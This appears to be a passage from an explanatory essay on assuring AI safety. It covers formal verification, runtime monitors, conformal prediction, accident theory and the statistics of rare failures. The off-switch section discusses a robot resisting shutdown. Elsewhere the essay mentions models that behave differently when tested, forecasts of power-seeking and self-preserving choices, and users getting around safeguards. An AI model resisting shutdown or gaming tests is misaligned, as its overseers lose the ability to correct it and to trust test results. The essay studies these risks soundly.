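*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this approach from software to AI systems that act in the world. The proposal combines a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects, and a *verifier*, which produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The certificate can be an absolute proof, an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of that bound that improves with more computation.

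They mainly argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence. OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated for months, and users got around its safety measures within a day of release. A system might also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory helped reduce the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. But a bridge has an unusually simple specification, since it mainly has to stay up under given loads.

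Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" and "causation" are hard to formalise, and suggest using several specifications at once or learning a distribution over them. Keles doubts that such difficulties can always be overcome. He compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat, since no formula defines a correct seat. By that standard, most of the behaviour of an AI system that deals mainly with people has no formal definition of correctness.

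The world model may be the bigger obstacle. Dalrymple and colleagues require it to cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification. Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that nobody can obtain models and data detailed enough for this, so proofs about the physical world will at best cover rough approximations over short periods. In Amazon's Tolleson collision, a proof that the drone's route avoided every mapped obstacle would have remained valid after the construction crew put up the crane, but it would not have stopped the drone from hitting it.

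Dalrymple and colleagues would answer that a world model should err on the side of caution. It could allow for a crane anywhere, and the verifier would then approve only a drone that can detect one and stop in time. This answer is good where the dangers are physical and engineers can list them, but much weaker for an AI that gives medical advice or negotiates contracts. Such an AI causes harm through people's decisions, and nobody has a cautious model of those. The software record supports the programme in one respect, because the verified parts held up very well. But their models described processors and operating systems, which people designed and documented.

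### Handing control to a simpler system

In *runtime assurance*, a complex controller such as a neural network operates a machine while a monitor tracks the machine's position and speed. Just before the machine enters a state from which a simple, verified controller could no longer keep it safe, the monitor hands control to the simple one. The safety guarantee holds however badly the neural network behaves, so engineers don't have to prove anything about the network.

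To find the switching point, engineers use *reachability analysis*, which works out every state a system could get into, given the actions and disturbances that the model allows. Dean and colleagues mention a reachability criterion as an example of the mathematical guarantees used in human-in-the-loop autonomy. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, with full braking as the simple controller, the calculation is short. If the car travels at speed *v*, the brakes take effect after a delay *τ* and they slow the car at a rate *a*, the distance it needs is

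$$d = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 20 m/s (72 km/h), a car travels 10 m during a delay of 0.5 seconds. Braking at 6 m/s² takes another 33 m, so the monitor must switch about 43 m before the obstacle. On ice, where the car might brake at only 2 m/s², braking takes 100 m and the monitor must switch 110 m before the obstacle. A monitor that checks only ten times a second needs a further 2 m, because the car covers that distance between checks.

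If the monitor assumes a dry road and the road is icy, the car will brake as designed and hit the obstacle at about 16 m/s, or 59 km/h. Engineers could make the monitor always use the 110 m figure, but then the car would brake for many obstacles that the main controller would have handled smoothly, and unnecessary stops in traffic can also be dangerous.

The monitor also needs accurate readings. In the Pendleton crashes, a monitor that used the same false altitude indication as the main controller would have treated the shutdown as safe, which would have been a common-cause failure.

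### Error limits learned from examples

For many tasks, nobody can write a specification. No formula defines what a tumour looks like on a scan, though doctors can label examples. Two statistical methods use labelled examples to provide a guarantee about the error rate.

In *selective prediction*, a system answers only if its confidence exceeds a threshold and otherwise abstains. Geifman and El-Yaniv showed in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) how to choose the threshold so that, with high probability, the error rate among the answers stays below a chosen limit. They tested this on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, counting an answer as right if the correct label was among the model's top five. They guaranteed an error rate of at most 2% with 99.9% probability while answering almost 60% of the cases, which left the rest for someone else to handle.

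*Conformal prediction* returns a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. Suppose a hospital wants the set to contain the right answer 90% of the time and has 99 labelled scans that the model did not see in training.

1. For each scan, it computes a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis. A high score means that the model did badly.
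2. It sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as the threshold.
3. For a new scan, it lists every diagnosis whose score would be at or below the threshold.

If the new scan comes from the same source as the others, the score of its correct diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the list includes the correct diagnosis. In general, with *n* examples and an allowed error rate *α*, the threshold is the score in place (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, and

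$$P(\text{the set contains the right answer}) \geq 1 - \alpha$$

The 90% guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, because a poor model produces longer lists. The 90% is an average over possible batches of examples, so using one particular batch of 99 can leave the true figure a few points higher or lower.

If a hospital acts automatically on single-entry lists and sends the rest to a doctor, the guarantee does not carry over to the automatic cases. Suppose that 50 of 100 scans get two-entry lists that always include the right diagnosis, and the other 50 get single entries, of which 10 are wrong. The lists include the right diagnosis 90% of the time overall, as guaranteed, but the automatic diagnoses are right only 80% of the time. To limit errors among the automatic cases, the hospital has to set a threshold specifically for them, as in selective prediction.

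Both guarantees also fail when the data shift. If the lists contain the right diagnosis for 95% of common cases and 45% of rare ones, and one patient in ten is a rare case, the overall figure is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. At a specialist clinic where half the patients are rare cases, the figure falls to 70%, although nobody has changed the model or the threshold. Engineers can correct for this by reweighting the examples if they know how the mix has changed, but often they find out only by labelling new cases.

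### Whether a machine should let people switch it off

A monitor or a doctor can take over from a machine only if it doesn't resist, and a capable agent might resist because it can't finish its task once it is switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) models this problem with a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose its action to a person, who can let it proceed or switch it off. The robot's goal is to do what the person wants, but it is unsure what that is.

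Suppose the robot's action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, and being off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. Deferring to a perfect judge, who would allow the good action and block the bad one, is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. Deferring to a judge who flips a coin is worth only 2, because the judge allows the action half the time whatever its value.

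More generally, if the judge is right with probability *r* in either case, deferring is worth 8*r* − 4(1 − *r*), or 12*r* − 4. That exceeds 4, the value of acting without asking, only if *r* is above two-thirds. Even a perfect judge adds only 4 to the value of acting, so if the delay loses more than that, it is better not to ask.

The robot in this game defers because it is uncertain, so its incentive to defer weakens as it grows more confident. If it puts the probability of a good outcome at 0.99, acting is worth 9.7, and deferring is better only if the judge is right more than about 98% of the time. This is fine if the confidence is justified, but a robot with badly wrong values could be just as confident, and people would need the off switch most in that case. Ryan Carey made this objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), with examples in which programmers' errors in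 the robot's reward function remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command.

Anthropic asks its Claude models, in the constitution it published in January 2026, not to undermine appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development, because the models may be mistaken or have flawed values. This should generally take priority over the models' other aims when they conflict, so a model is not supposed to stop deferring to oversight merely because it feels sure. Anthropic uses the constitution in training, but this does not prove that a model will follow it.

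## Accident research: are serious failures normal in complex systems?

Engineers add monitors, backups and alarms to catch failures they can't rule out. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however many safeguards they have, and that the safeguards themselves can cause accidents. Other researchers replied that some organisations run dangerous technology for long periods with very few accidents. Both arguments have since been applied to AI.

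### Complexity and coupling

Perrow's *normal accident theory* starts from the premise that equipment breaks, designs have flaws and operators make mistakes. These failures usually do little harm, but occasionally two or more small ones interact in a way that nobody anticipated. The outcome then depends on two properties of the system.

*Interactive complexity* is the potential for parts to affect each other in unplanned ways that operators can't immediately see or understand. Feedback loops, shared connections and instruments that measure conditions indirectly all increase it. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another is complex in this sense. An assembly line is *linear*, because a breakdown in the middle won't interact unexpectedly with one near the end.

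*Tight coupling* means that trouble in one part quickly affects others, and operators can't delay steps, reorder them or easily make substitutions. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since someone can stand in for an absent teacher and a dean can reverse a bad decision. A dam is linear but tightly coupled, so its failure may be impossible to stop even if it is easy to understand.

The two properties form a chart. These examples are from Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*:

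| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, the post office | Universities, research firms |

Perrow expects systems that are both complex and tightly coupled to have *system accidents*, in which failures interact and spread before operators can work out what is happening. He calls these accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, not because they are frequent. Accidents in which a component simply fails are far more common, and he thinks people could prevent those. If a system accident could kill hundreds of people at once, he wants society to abandon the system, scale it back or redesign it.

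Such systems are also hard to manage because they need both central and local control, and Perrow saw no clear way to have both. Tight coupling requires central control, because responses must be fast and only the top levels see the whole system. But only the operators on the spot can make sense of small, unexpected failures, so complexity requires local control as well.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Perrow counts four failures in the accident. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have handled any one of them alone, but together they produced readings that were accurate but misleading. The operators followed their training and cut back the emergency water injection, which made things worse. More than half of the core melted. According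 to Perrow, someone who arrived about two hours into the accident saved the rest.

The accident fits Perrow's theory well, but it also fits other explanations. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) points to years of minor anomalies that staff had handled with improvised workarounds, until these became standard practice. The presidential commission blamed the regulator's and the industry's approach to safety. Perrow himself thought that people at the company had not tried very hard to prevent accidents. The case therefore shows how small failures can combine, but it doesn't establish the theory's claim that a careful company would eventually have had the same accident.

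Perrow was strict about which later disasters he called normal accidents. He excluded Chernobyl, the *Challenger* explosion and the Bhopal gas leak, which killed at least 4,000 people, because he judged that all three came from large and avoidable mistakes.

Bhopal also led him to conclude that catastrophes are hard to produce even where accidents happen easily. A gas leak kills thousands only if the wind blows the wrong way, many people live nearby and nobody warns them. The US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly as Bhopal, but the other conditions were missing. Some of those conditions depend on luck and others on containment, such as warning people in time. When the Vajont dam in Italy failed without warning, 3,000 people died. Only a few died when the Teton dam failed in the United States, where people had a few hours' notice.

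### How a safeguard can cause an accident

In 1966, part of the core of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan melted after a piece of zirconium broke off and blocked the flow of coolant. Engineers had installed the zirconium as an extra safety feature. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, cite this among the evidence for Perrow's view that each safeguard is one more part that can break or interact with the others.

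Safeguards can also encourage people to take risks. NASA launched *Challenger* in cold weather partly because managers trusted a second O-ring seal to hold if the first one failed, but the first seal's failure led the second to fail. Safeguards can confuse people as well. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) mentions two pressure gauges at Three Mile Island that gave conflicting readings during the accident.

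Perrow concluded that efforts to make these systems safer add complexity and so make accidents more likely. Dulac and colleagues accept his examples but reject the conclusion, because the only engineering remedy he considers is redundancy. Engineers can also replace a hazardous material, remove needless complexity or shape connectors so that they fit only the right socket. They can add protections that help whatever the cause of an accident, such as lifeboats on a ship. This reply is convincing because several of these measures make a system simpler.

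 Perrow's examples also don't show whether safeguards cause more accidents than they prevent, since an accident that never happened rarely gets an investigation.

### Organisations with few accidents

Researchers including Karlene Roberts, Todd La Porte and Karl Weick studied organisations that do dangerous work with few serious accidents, such as aircraft carriers and US air traffic control. They called them *high-reliability organisations* and credited four practices:

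- Leaders treat safety and performance as joint priorities, and the whole organisation agrees.
- Staff share central rules and training but can act on their own. On a carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing.
- People learn from near misses and simulations as well as from accidents.
- Several people or devices cover each critical task. At least three people control the setting of the gear that stops a landing aircraft.

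The second practice answers Perrow's dilemma by combining central rules with local decisions. But Dulac and colleagues point out that the sailor can make only one simple decision, to abort. They also argue that these organisations are not complex and tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far apart, so they have time to correct a mistake. A carrier in peacetime can postpone flights in bad weather. On this reading, air traffic control is safe because people loosened the coupling, as Perrow recommends.

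The definition of high reliability is weak too. Roberts counts an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. A plant that could fail at any second would meet that standard even if it had a catastrophe every day, because it would avoid more than 86,000 others in the same day. Dulac and colleagues would instead compare accident rates over a common period of activity, and they note that aircraft carrier landings have a relatively high accident rate.

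### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared normal accident theory and high-reliability theory in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using accidents and near misses in the US nuclear defence system. The system was a fair test of high-reliability theory because no accident had started a nuclear war. If the theory was right, the records should have shown an organisation that trained well and learned from its mistakes.

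Sagan found that training was often ineffective, that people often failed to learn from accidents and sometimes drew counterproductive lessons, and that groups within the system protected their own interests at the expense of safety. He judged that normal accident theory explained the record better. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) describes one such false alert. In 1979, training data entered the missile-warning computers at the same time as a brief circuit failure, and the United States began preparing to retaliate against a Soviet attack that did not exist.

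The test is evidence against the claim that good practices explain the safe record, but weaker evidence that an accidental war was inevitable, because people caught every false alarm. Someone who trusts the safeguards can see each near miss as a sign that they worked, while a follower of Perrow can see it as luck.

### Leveson's account: constraints that nobody enforced

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks both theories wrongly treat accidents as chains of failures, because an accident can happen even when every component works as specified. When the Mars Polar Lander's legs unfolded during descent, they produced spurious signals. The software treated these as a landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines, so the spacecraft crashed. Both the legs and the software had worked as designed, so more reliable legs or a second copy of the software would not have helped.

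Leveson's model, STAMP, treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts start with *safety constraints*, such as "the descent engines must stay on until the lander reaches the surface". They then identify who or what enforces each constraint, from software and operators up to managers and regulators. Each of these controllers needs an accurate picture of the system and feedback to keep it accurate. In this model, an accident happens when the controls fail to enforce a constraint.

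Dulac and colleagues apply this to Walkerton, Ontario, where contaminated drinking water made 2,400 people ill and killed seven. The government had closed its water-testing laboratory, and the private companies that replaced it did not have to report contamination to the ministries responsible, so officials lost the feedback they needed to do their jobs. In Amazon's Pendleton crashes, the equivalent constraint is that a drone must not cut its power in the air, and the controller relied on a false altitude reading.

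This approach is more useful to a designer than Perrow's because it produces a list of things to check before an accident. However, it does not predict how often accidents will happen, and after an accident, an analyst can nearly always name a constraint that someone should have enforced.

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply accident research to AI. They object to the idea that disasters come from unforeseeable interactions, arguing that people usually knew about the hazards and did not act on them. They also argue that a model's benchmark scores cannot establish that a system is safe, since safety depends on how people and organisations use the model.

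### Early applications to AI

Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, argued that many AI systems are complex because people can't see how the systems reach their outputs, and tightly coupled because the systems act too fast for people to intervene. He expected the worst problems where rivals compete on speed, as in financial trading and war. He made an exception for slower uses, such as risk scores in court, where people have a chance to notice errors before the court acts. His remedies include limiting an AI's speed or autonomy outside its intended conditions and using a variety of models, so that one flaw doesn't affect every system at once.

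In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) described the AI of the time as complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few systems connected models to one another. They expected coupling to tighten and thought a normal accident was "only a matter of time". They suggested loosening the coupling with a screen that asks the user to confirm an action. They cited Chernobyl as a disaster that unfolded much as Perrow had outlined, although Perrow did not class it as a system accident.

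Williams and Yampolskiy turned the theory into a scoring scheme. An analyst rates the coupling and complexity around an AI component, then how quickly its outputs take effect, how easily people can observe it and how easily they can correct it. Williams and Yampolskiy estimated the maximum damage from a Roomba robot vacuum at a few hundred dollars. They later added a footnote about a similar robot that had become tangled in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, who needed paramedics. The scheme gives analysts useful questions, but its scores depend on which failures they can imagine.

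### Military software

Ding thinks both older theories focus on too late a stage in a system's life, after the armed forces have started using it. He studied three accidents and one success, and traced each to how the military bought and developed the software.

In 1988, the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. The display did not show the rate of change in altitude, so the crew had to work it out by comparing readings. Matt Jaffe, an engineer with combat experience at the contractor RCA, had argued during development for an indicator that showed it. The 153-page report of the official investigation mentioned the captain more than 70 times but never mentioned RCA.

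The Patriot air-defence system allows a closer comparison of the theories because it had both a problem that was hard to foresee and one that people already knew about. In 2003, three of its 12 engagements in Iraq involved friendly aircraft. In one, radars operating close together produced a false missile track, and a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy jet. That was an unexpected interaction of the kind Perrow describes. The system's trouble telling friend from foe was central to the other incidents. It had already appeared in training exercises, and nobody had fixed it.

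The third accident Ding examines is the 2017 collision of the destroyer *John S. McCain* with an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. The designers of the ship's touch-screen steering had not consulted the Navy's own experts on how people use equipment. His example of a success is the software that planned flights for the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. When it had trouble handling the number of flights, developers who were used to working closely with its users fixed it within 12 hours.

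Ding's study is stronger than a study of accidents alone because it includes a success. But the evacuation was a single mission, and a planning error there would have had less serious consequences than a missile launch. Ding acknowledges that several causes overlap in each accident. His evidence supports involving users early, but it doesn't show how many accidents that would prevent.

### AI agents

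Agents act on other software directly, which has tightened the coupling that concerned Bianchi and colleagues. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, considers a proposal to let agents respond first when a company's software breaks, and call a person only if they can't fix it. He expects this to work in many cases, but he worries about those in which an agent's repairs make the problem worse. People would then join late and have to understand both the original fault and everything the agent had changed, perhaps while it was still making changes. This is a prediction, but it follows the same logic as Perrow's examples of harmful safeguards.

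*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) warns that errors spread faster among agents that are closely connected and similar, which supports Maas's case for variety. *EAIR* (2026) looks for risks at the boundaries between a company's agents, an approach close to Leveson's.

Others borrow from high-reliability research. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a system that runs each task through several agents, and presents their consensus as a form of "deference to expertise", a principle from that research. The comparison is loose, because a single sailor who sees a problem on an aircraft carrier can stop a landing, and a majority vote would overrule that sailor.

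### Three AI systems on Perrow's chart

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cautions that applying Perrow's theory to an AI deployment requires describing the deployment's actual interactions. The placements below therefore apply to particular uses, and another use of the same model could be placed differently.

| System | Interactions | Coupling | Design change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score that a judge reads | Fairly linear | Loose | Keep time for review between score and decision |
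| Fleet of delivery drones | Fairly linear | Tight | Hold other flights when one drone is lost |
| Agent that repairs a company's servers | Complex | Tight | Allow only reversible changes, with a pause after each |

If a court automatically detained everyone with a high score, the coupling would tighten without any change to the score. An automatic hold after the first crane collision in Tolleson might have saved Amazon's second drone. The repair agent would also be less complex if it could access only a few well-understood services, but it would be slower, and speed is a large part of the reason to use an agent.

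The chart ranks systems by how vulnerable they are to system accidents, not by how much harm they cause in total. A risk score used in a linear, loosely coupled system can still lead to unfair treatment of thousands of people, even though such systems are the least prone to system accidents.

### What case studies can establish

Accident investigations are good at revealing mechanisms that few people would have guessed, such as a lander's legs switching off its engines. But because they start with accidents, they are poor at showing how often a mechanism leads to one. Perrow made this criticism himself. Investigators who find conditions A and B at a plant blame them for the accident, but nobody examines the plants that had A and B and no accident. If 100 plants have both conditions and two of them have accidents, A and B are present in every accident, yet 98% of the plants with both conditions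 have no accident.

Barkett and colleagues apply the lessons of *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX to AI companies. They argue that repeated success leads organisations to accept growing risks, but acknowledge that their evidence also fits companies that are learning under difficult conditions. To distinguish the two, they propose checking whether changes to a company's safety policies follow new safety information, which would suggest learning, or moves by competitors, which would suggest slipping standards.

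Normal accident theory is harder to test because it sets no time limit. A complex, tightly coupled system that has run safely for 50 years does not refute it, since an accident may still be coming. After an accident, analysts can disagree about whether it was a system accident, as they do about Chernobyl. A fairer test would rate systems for complexity and coupling in advance, then compare their accident rates for the same amount of use.

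Williams and Yampolskiy cite an argument by Shrivastava and colleagues that inevitability can be "immaterial for practical purposes", because a system may be retired before the accident happens. Suppose a type of plant has an average of one serious accident per 10,000 years of operation. A single plant that runs for 40 years has a 0.4% chance of one, which its owner might accept. Among 400 such plants over the same period, the chance of at least one accident is about 80%. Companies can run far more than 400 copies of an AI agent, so an accident in at least one copy may be likely even if the average interval between accidents is very long.

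## How much testing it takes to show that failures are rare

Nobody knows the average interval between accidents for a new system. Developers have to estimate that interval from tests, and a test of a good system may contain no failures.

### The rule of three

A system that fails independently on each task with probability *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of completing *n* tasks without a failure. A clean record is evidence against any value of *p* that makes this chance small. Setting it to 5% gives

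$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small, and −ln 0.05 is about 3. This is the *rule of three*: after *n* clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. A surgeon with 100 clean operations can rule out only complication rates above about 3%.

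An agent that completes 10,000 tasks without failing could still have a failure rate of 0.03%, which would mean 300 failures a day at a million tasks a day. The true rate could also be zero, and the test can't distinguish the two. A single failure in a test of *n* tasks raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/*n*, so the developers would need nearly 16,000 tasks to support the same bound of 0.03%.

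The 95% means that if the rate were above the bound, a clean run of this length would happen less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the rate is below the bound, which also depends on what people had reason to believe about the agent before the test.

### Three billion flight hours

Civil aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. This target is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a critical system with this failure rate would still have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

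By the rule of three, showing that a system meets the target takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years for a single copy. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per ten-hour mission. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait for the first failure would be 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought few projects could afford to test more than ten copies.

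Fixing bugs during testing doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to the failure rate of an experimental program as its programmers removed bugs. On that trend, the program would have met the requirement after 23 fixes, but the last of those bugs would have taken about 340,000 years to appear. Frequent bugs tend to show up early, so the ones that remain are rare. Littlewood and Strigini mention some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

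Such reliable software may still be possible to build. Some products have achieved very high reliability, according to statistics from many copies in service, but those statistics can be collected only after release.

### 275 million miles

Driverless cars have a less demanding target than airliners because human drivers have more accidents than airliners do. In 2013, US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (*Driving to Safety*, 2016) calculated that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

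That only sets an upper limit on the rate. To estimate a rate of this size to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles and cause about 96 deaths, which would take 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before release. A company that already carries passengers collects miles much faster, but its passengers and other road users share the risks of the test.

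Peter Bishop, an engineer at the safety consultancy Adelard, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. Seat belts and airbags stop most crashes from killing anyone, and driverless cars have them too. In the mailing-list discussion *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?* (Bishop, 2016), he estimated that a million miles would be enough to compare crash rates. Thomas (2016) replied that the driverless cars would have to face the same conditions as the human drivers, equally often. Bishop's method also assumes that driverless cars' crashes are no more severe than human drivers' crashes, and a million miles of driving can't show that.

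### Starting from a prior belief

Engineers usually know something about a car before it goes on the road. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) use Bayesian statistics to combine this knowledge with test results. In their example, engineers start out 90% confident that a car meets a design goal of 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles, one hundredth of the rate for human drivers.

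The engineers don't have to specify how bad the car might be in the remaining 10% of cases. The method assumes the least favourable possibility, a car only just worse than a human driver, because clean miles take longest to expose such a car. The odds that the car is good therefore start at 9 to 1, and they must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. Driving *n* miles without a death multiplies the odds by

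$$e^{(p-\varepsilon)n}$$

where *p* is the human death rate per mile and *ε* is the design goal. Raising the odds from 9 to 19 takes 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. But engineers who start with only 10% confidence have odds of 1 to 9 and need 476 million miles.

The saving therefore depends on whether the engineers can justify the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that they could do so with a simple, verified safety subsystem that can stop the car, much like the backup controller in runtime assurance. Littlewood and Strigini are more sceptical of confidence based on a developer's track record. If a method has succeeded on all ten of its previous projects, and nothing else is known about it, they would still give the next project a 1-in-12 chance of failing, and even that assumes the new project is similar to the old ones.

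One death can also remove most of the advantage of prior confidence. To support a claim of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, engineers with 90% prior confidence need about 190 million miles of testing if nobody dies and 3.9 billion if one person does.

### Faster and harder tests

*Accelerated testing* is meant to produce failures sooner than ordinary use would. Pan and colleagues describe three ways to do this for AI: running more tasks in the same time, feeding the system corrupted or adversarial data, and making its surroundings harsher, for example with bad weather or broken tools.

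Running tests faster than real time helps most with systems that are normally idle. Butler and Finelli calculated that 1.3 years of testing could show that a system receiving one input a day meets their one-in-a-billion requirement, if each test took a tenth of a second. Flight-control software already receives ten or more inputs a second, so its tests can't be sped up much. Testers also have to check every answer, which can take longer than producing it.

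Concentrating on dangerous inputs can reduce the number of tests much more. Suppose one in 1,000 of an agent's tasks involves deleting data, and only those tasks can do serious harm. If the agent completes 10,000 deletion tasks safely, its rate of serious failure on them is at most about 0.03%, so its rate over all tasks is at most about 3 in 10 million. Random testing would need 10 million tasks to show this. But the overall limit doesn't hold if the agent can also do serious harm in other tasks, such as sending an email.

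Another weakness of stress tests is that software has no general measure of strain. A beam that holds twice its normal load will presumably hold the normal load, because more weight puts more strain on the same material. But Littlewood and Strigini note that software fails on specific, non-obvious combinations of events, so a program can handle an unusually large number of requests and then fail on a single ordinary one.

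Simulation can supply enormous numbers of tests. By 2020, Waymo had driven more than 10 billion miles in simulation and more than 20 million on public roads. If simulated miles counted the same as road miles, they would exceed even the 8.8 billion above. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledge that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, but they point out that the main doubt is then about the test equipment and the *oracle*, the means of deciding whether each result is correct. More runs won't reveal a kind of failure that the oracle can't recognise.

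### Forecasting from the most failure-prone inputs

A pass-or-fail test doesn't record near misses. A language model may refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply on the thousandth, so a single refusal doesn't show that it will always refuse. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a study led by Anthropic researchers, therefore estimates the probability that each query will produce the unwanted behaviour. It then uses the highest of these probabilities to forecast the model's behaviour over many more queries.

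Let *Q*(*n*) be the probability for the most failure-prone query that one would expect among *n*. Their method assumes that, for large *n*,

$$-\ln Q(n) = c\,n^{-k}$$

and estimates the constants *c* and *k* from the ten highest probabilities in the test. For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries succeeds once in a million attempts, and the worst of 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000. The left-hand side has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, a drop of one-third. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase, the worst of 10,000 queries will succeed about once in 460 attempts and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60. The developers could see this coming without having observed one harmful answer.

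Jones and colleagues tried this on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but it was off by a factor of about 50 on average, so some of the misses were very large. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. This improvement is useful because forecasts that are too low give developers false confidence.

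Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation. A smaller, more realistic test checked whole answers sampled from Claude 3.5 Haiku for key information, and its typical error was only a factor of about 1.5.

They also forecast whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose power-seeking or self-preserving options in multiple-choice questions under different developer instructions. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 when no instruction in the sample had made the model more likely than not to choose such an option, which is when developers would most need a forecast.

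The method is promising for estimating the effect of scale alone. Jones and colleagues never forecast beyond about a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, and they drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source. But people who want to misuse a model will change their queries when the old ones fail.

### When a clean record misleads

In the rule of three, *n* counts only independent trials. If 10,000 tasks are really 100 tasks with 100 slight rewordings each, and the agent treats all the rewordings alike, then *n* is 100 and the bound is 3% instead of 0.03%. Failures outside the laboratory also come in bursts. Pan and colleagues examined how often driverless test cars in California dropped out of autonomous mode between 2017 and 2019. Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent events would, and Pony AI's varied three times as much. After allowing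 for this, the researchers could no longer distinguish a slight improvement in Waymo's rate from chance.

When tests are correlated, a longer run without failures can be less convincing. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), an assessor is 75% confident that some safety software fails at most once in 100,000 uses, and wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. If the assessor suspects at all that successes tend to cluster, the minimum confidence that the evidence supports rises at first and then falls as tests without failures accumulate. A very long run without failures may mean that the software is good, but it may also mean that the tests are too easy or that the oracle, which judges whether each test passed, misses failures. A few failures can then be reassuring, because they show that the tests can detect them.

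Tests also have to resemble the intended use. If only 100 of the agent's 10,000 test tasks were in Spanish, the bound for Spanish tasks is 3%, and a company in Madrid should use that figure. Drug-safety specialists do the same for patients of different ages and sexes, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

Updates raise a similar problem because the old tests were run on a different system. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven its 69 million miles without a failure and then receives new software. If the engineers are certain that the new version is at least as safe, they need no more miles. If they are 99% sure, they need 19 million more. If they are 80% sure, they need 170 million more, which exceeds the original 69 million because the 90% confidence in the design goal applied only to the old version.

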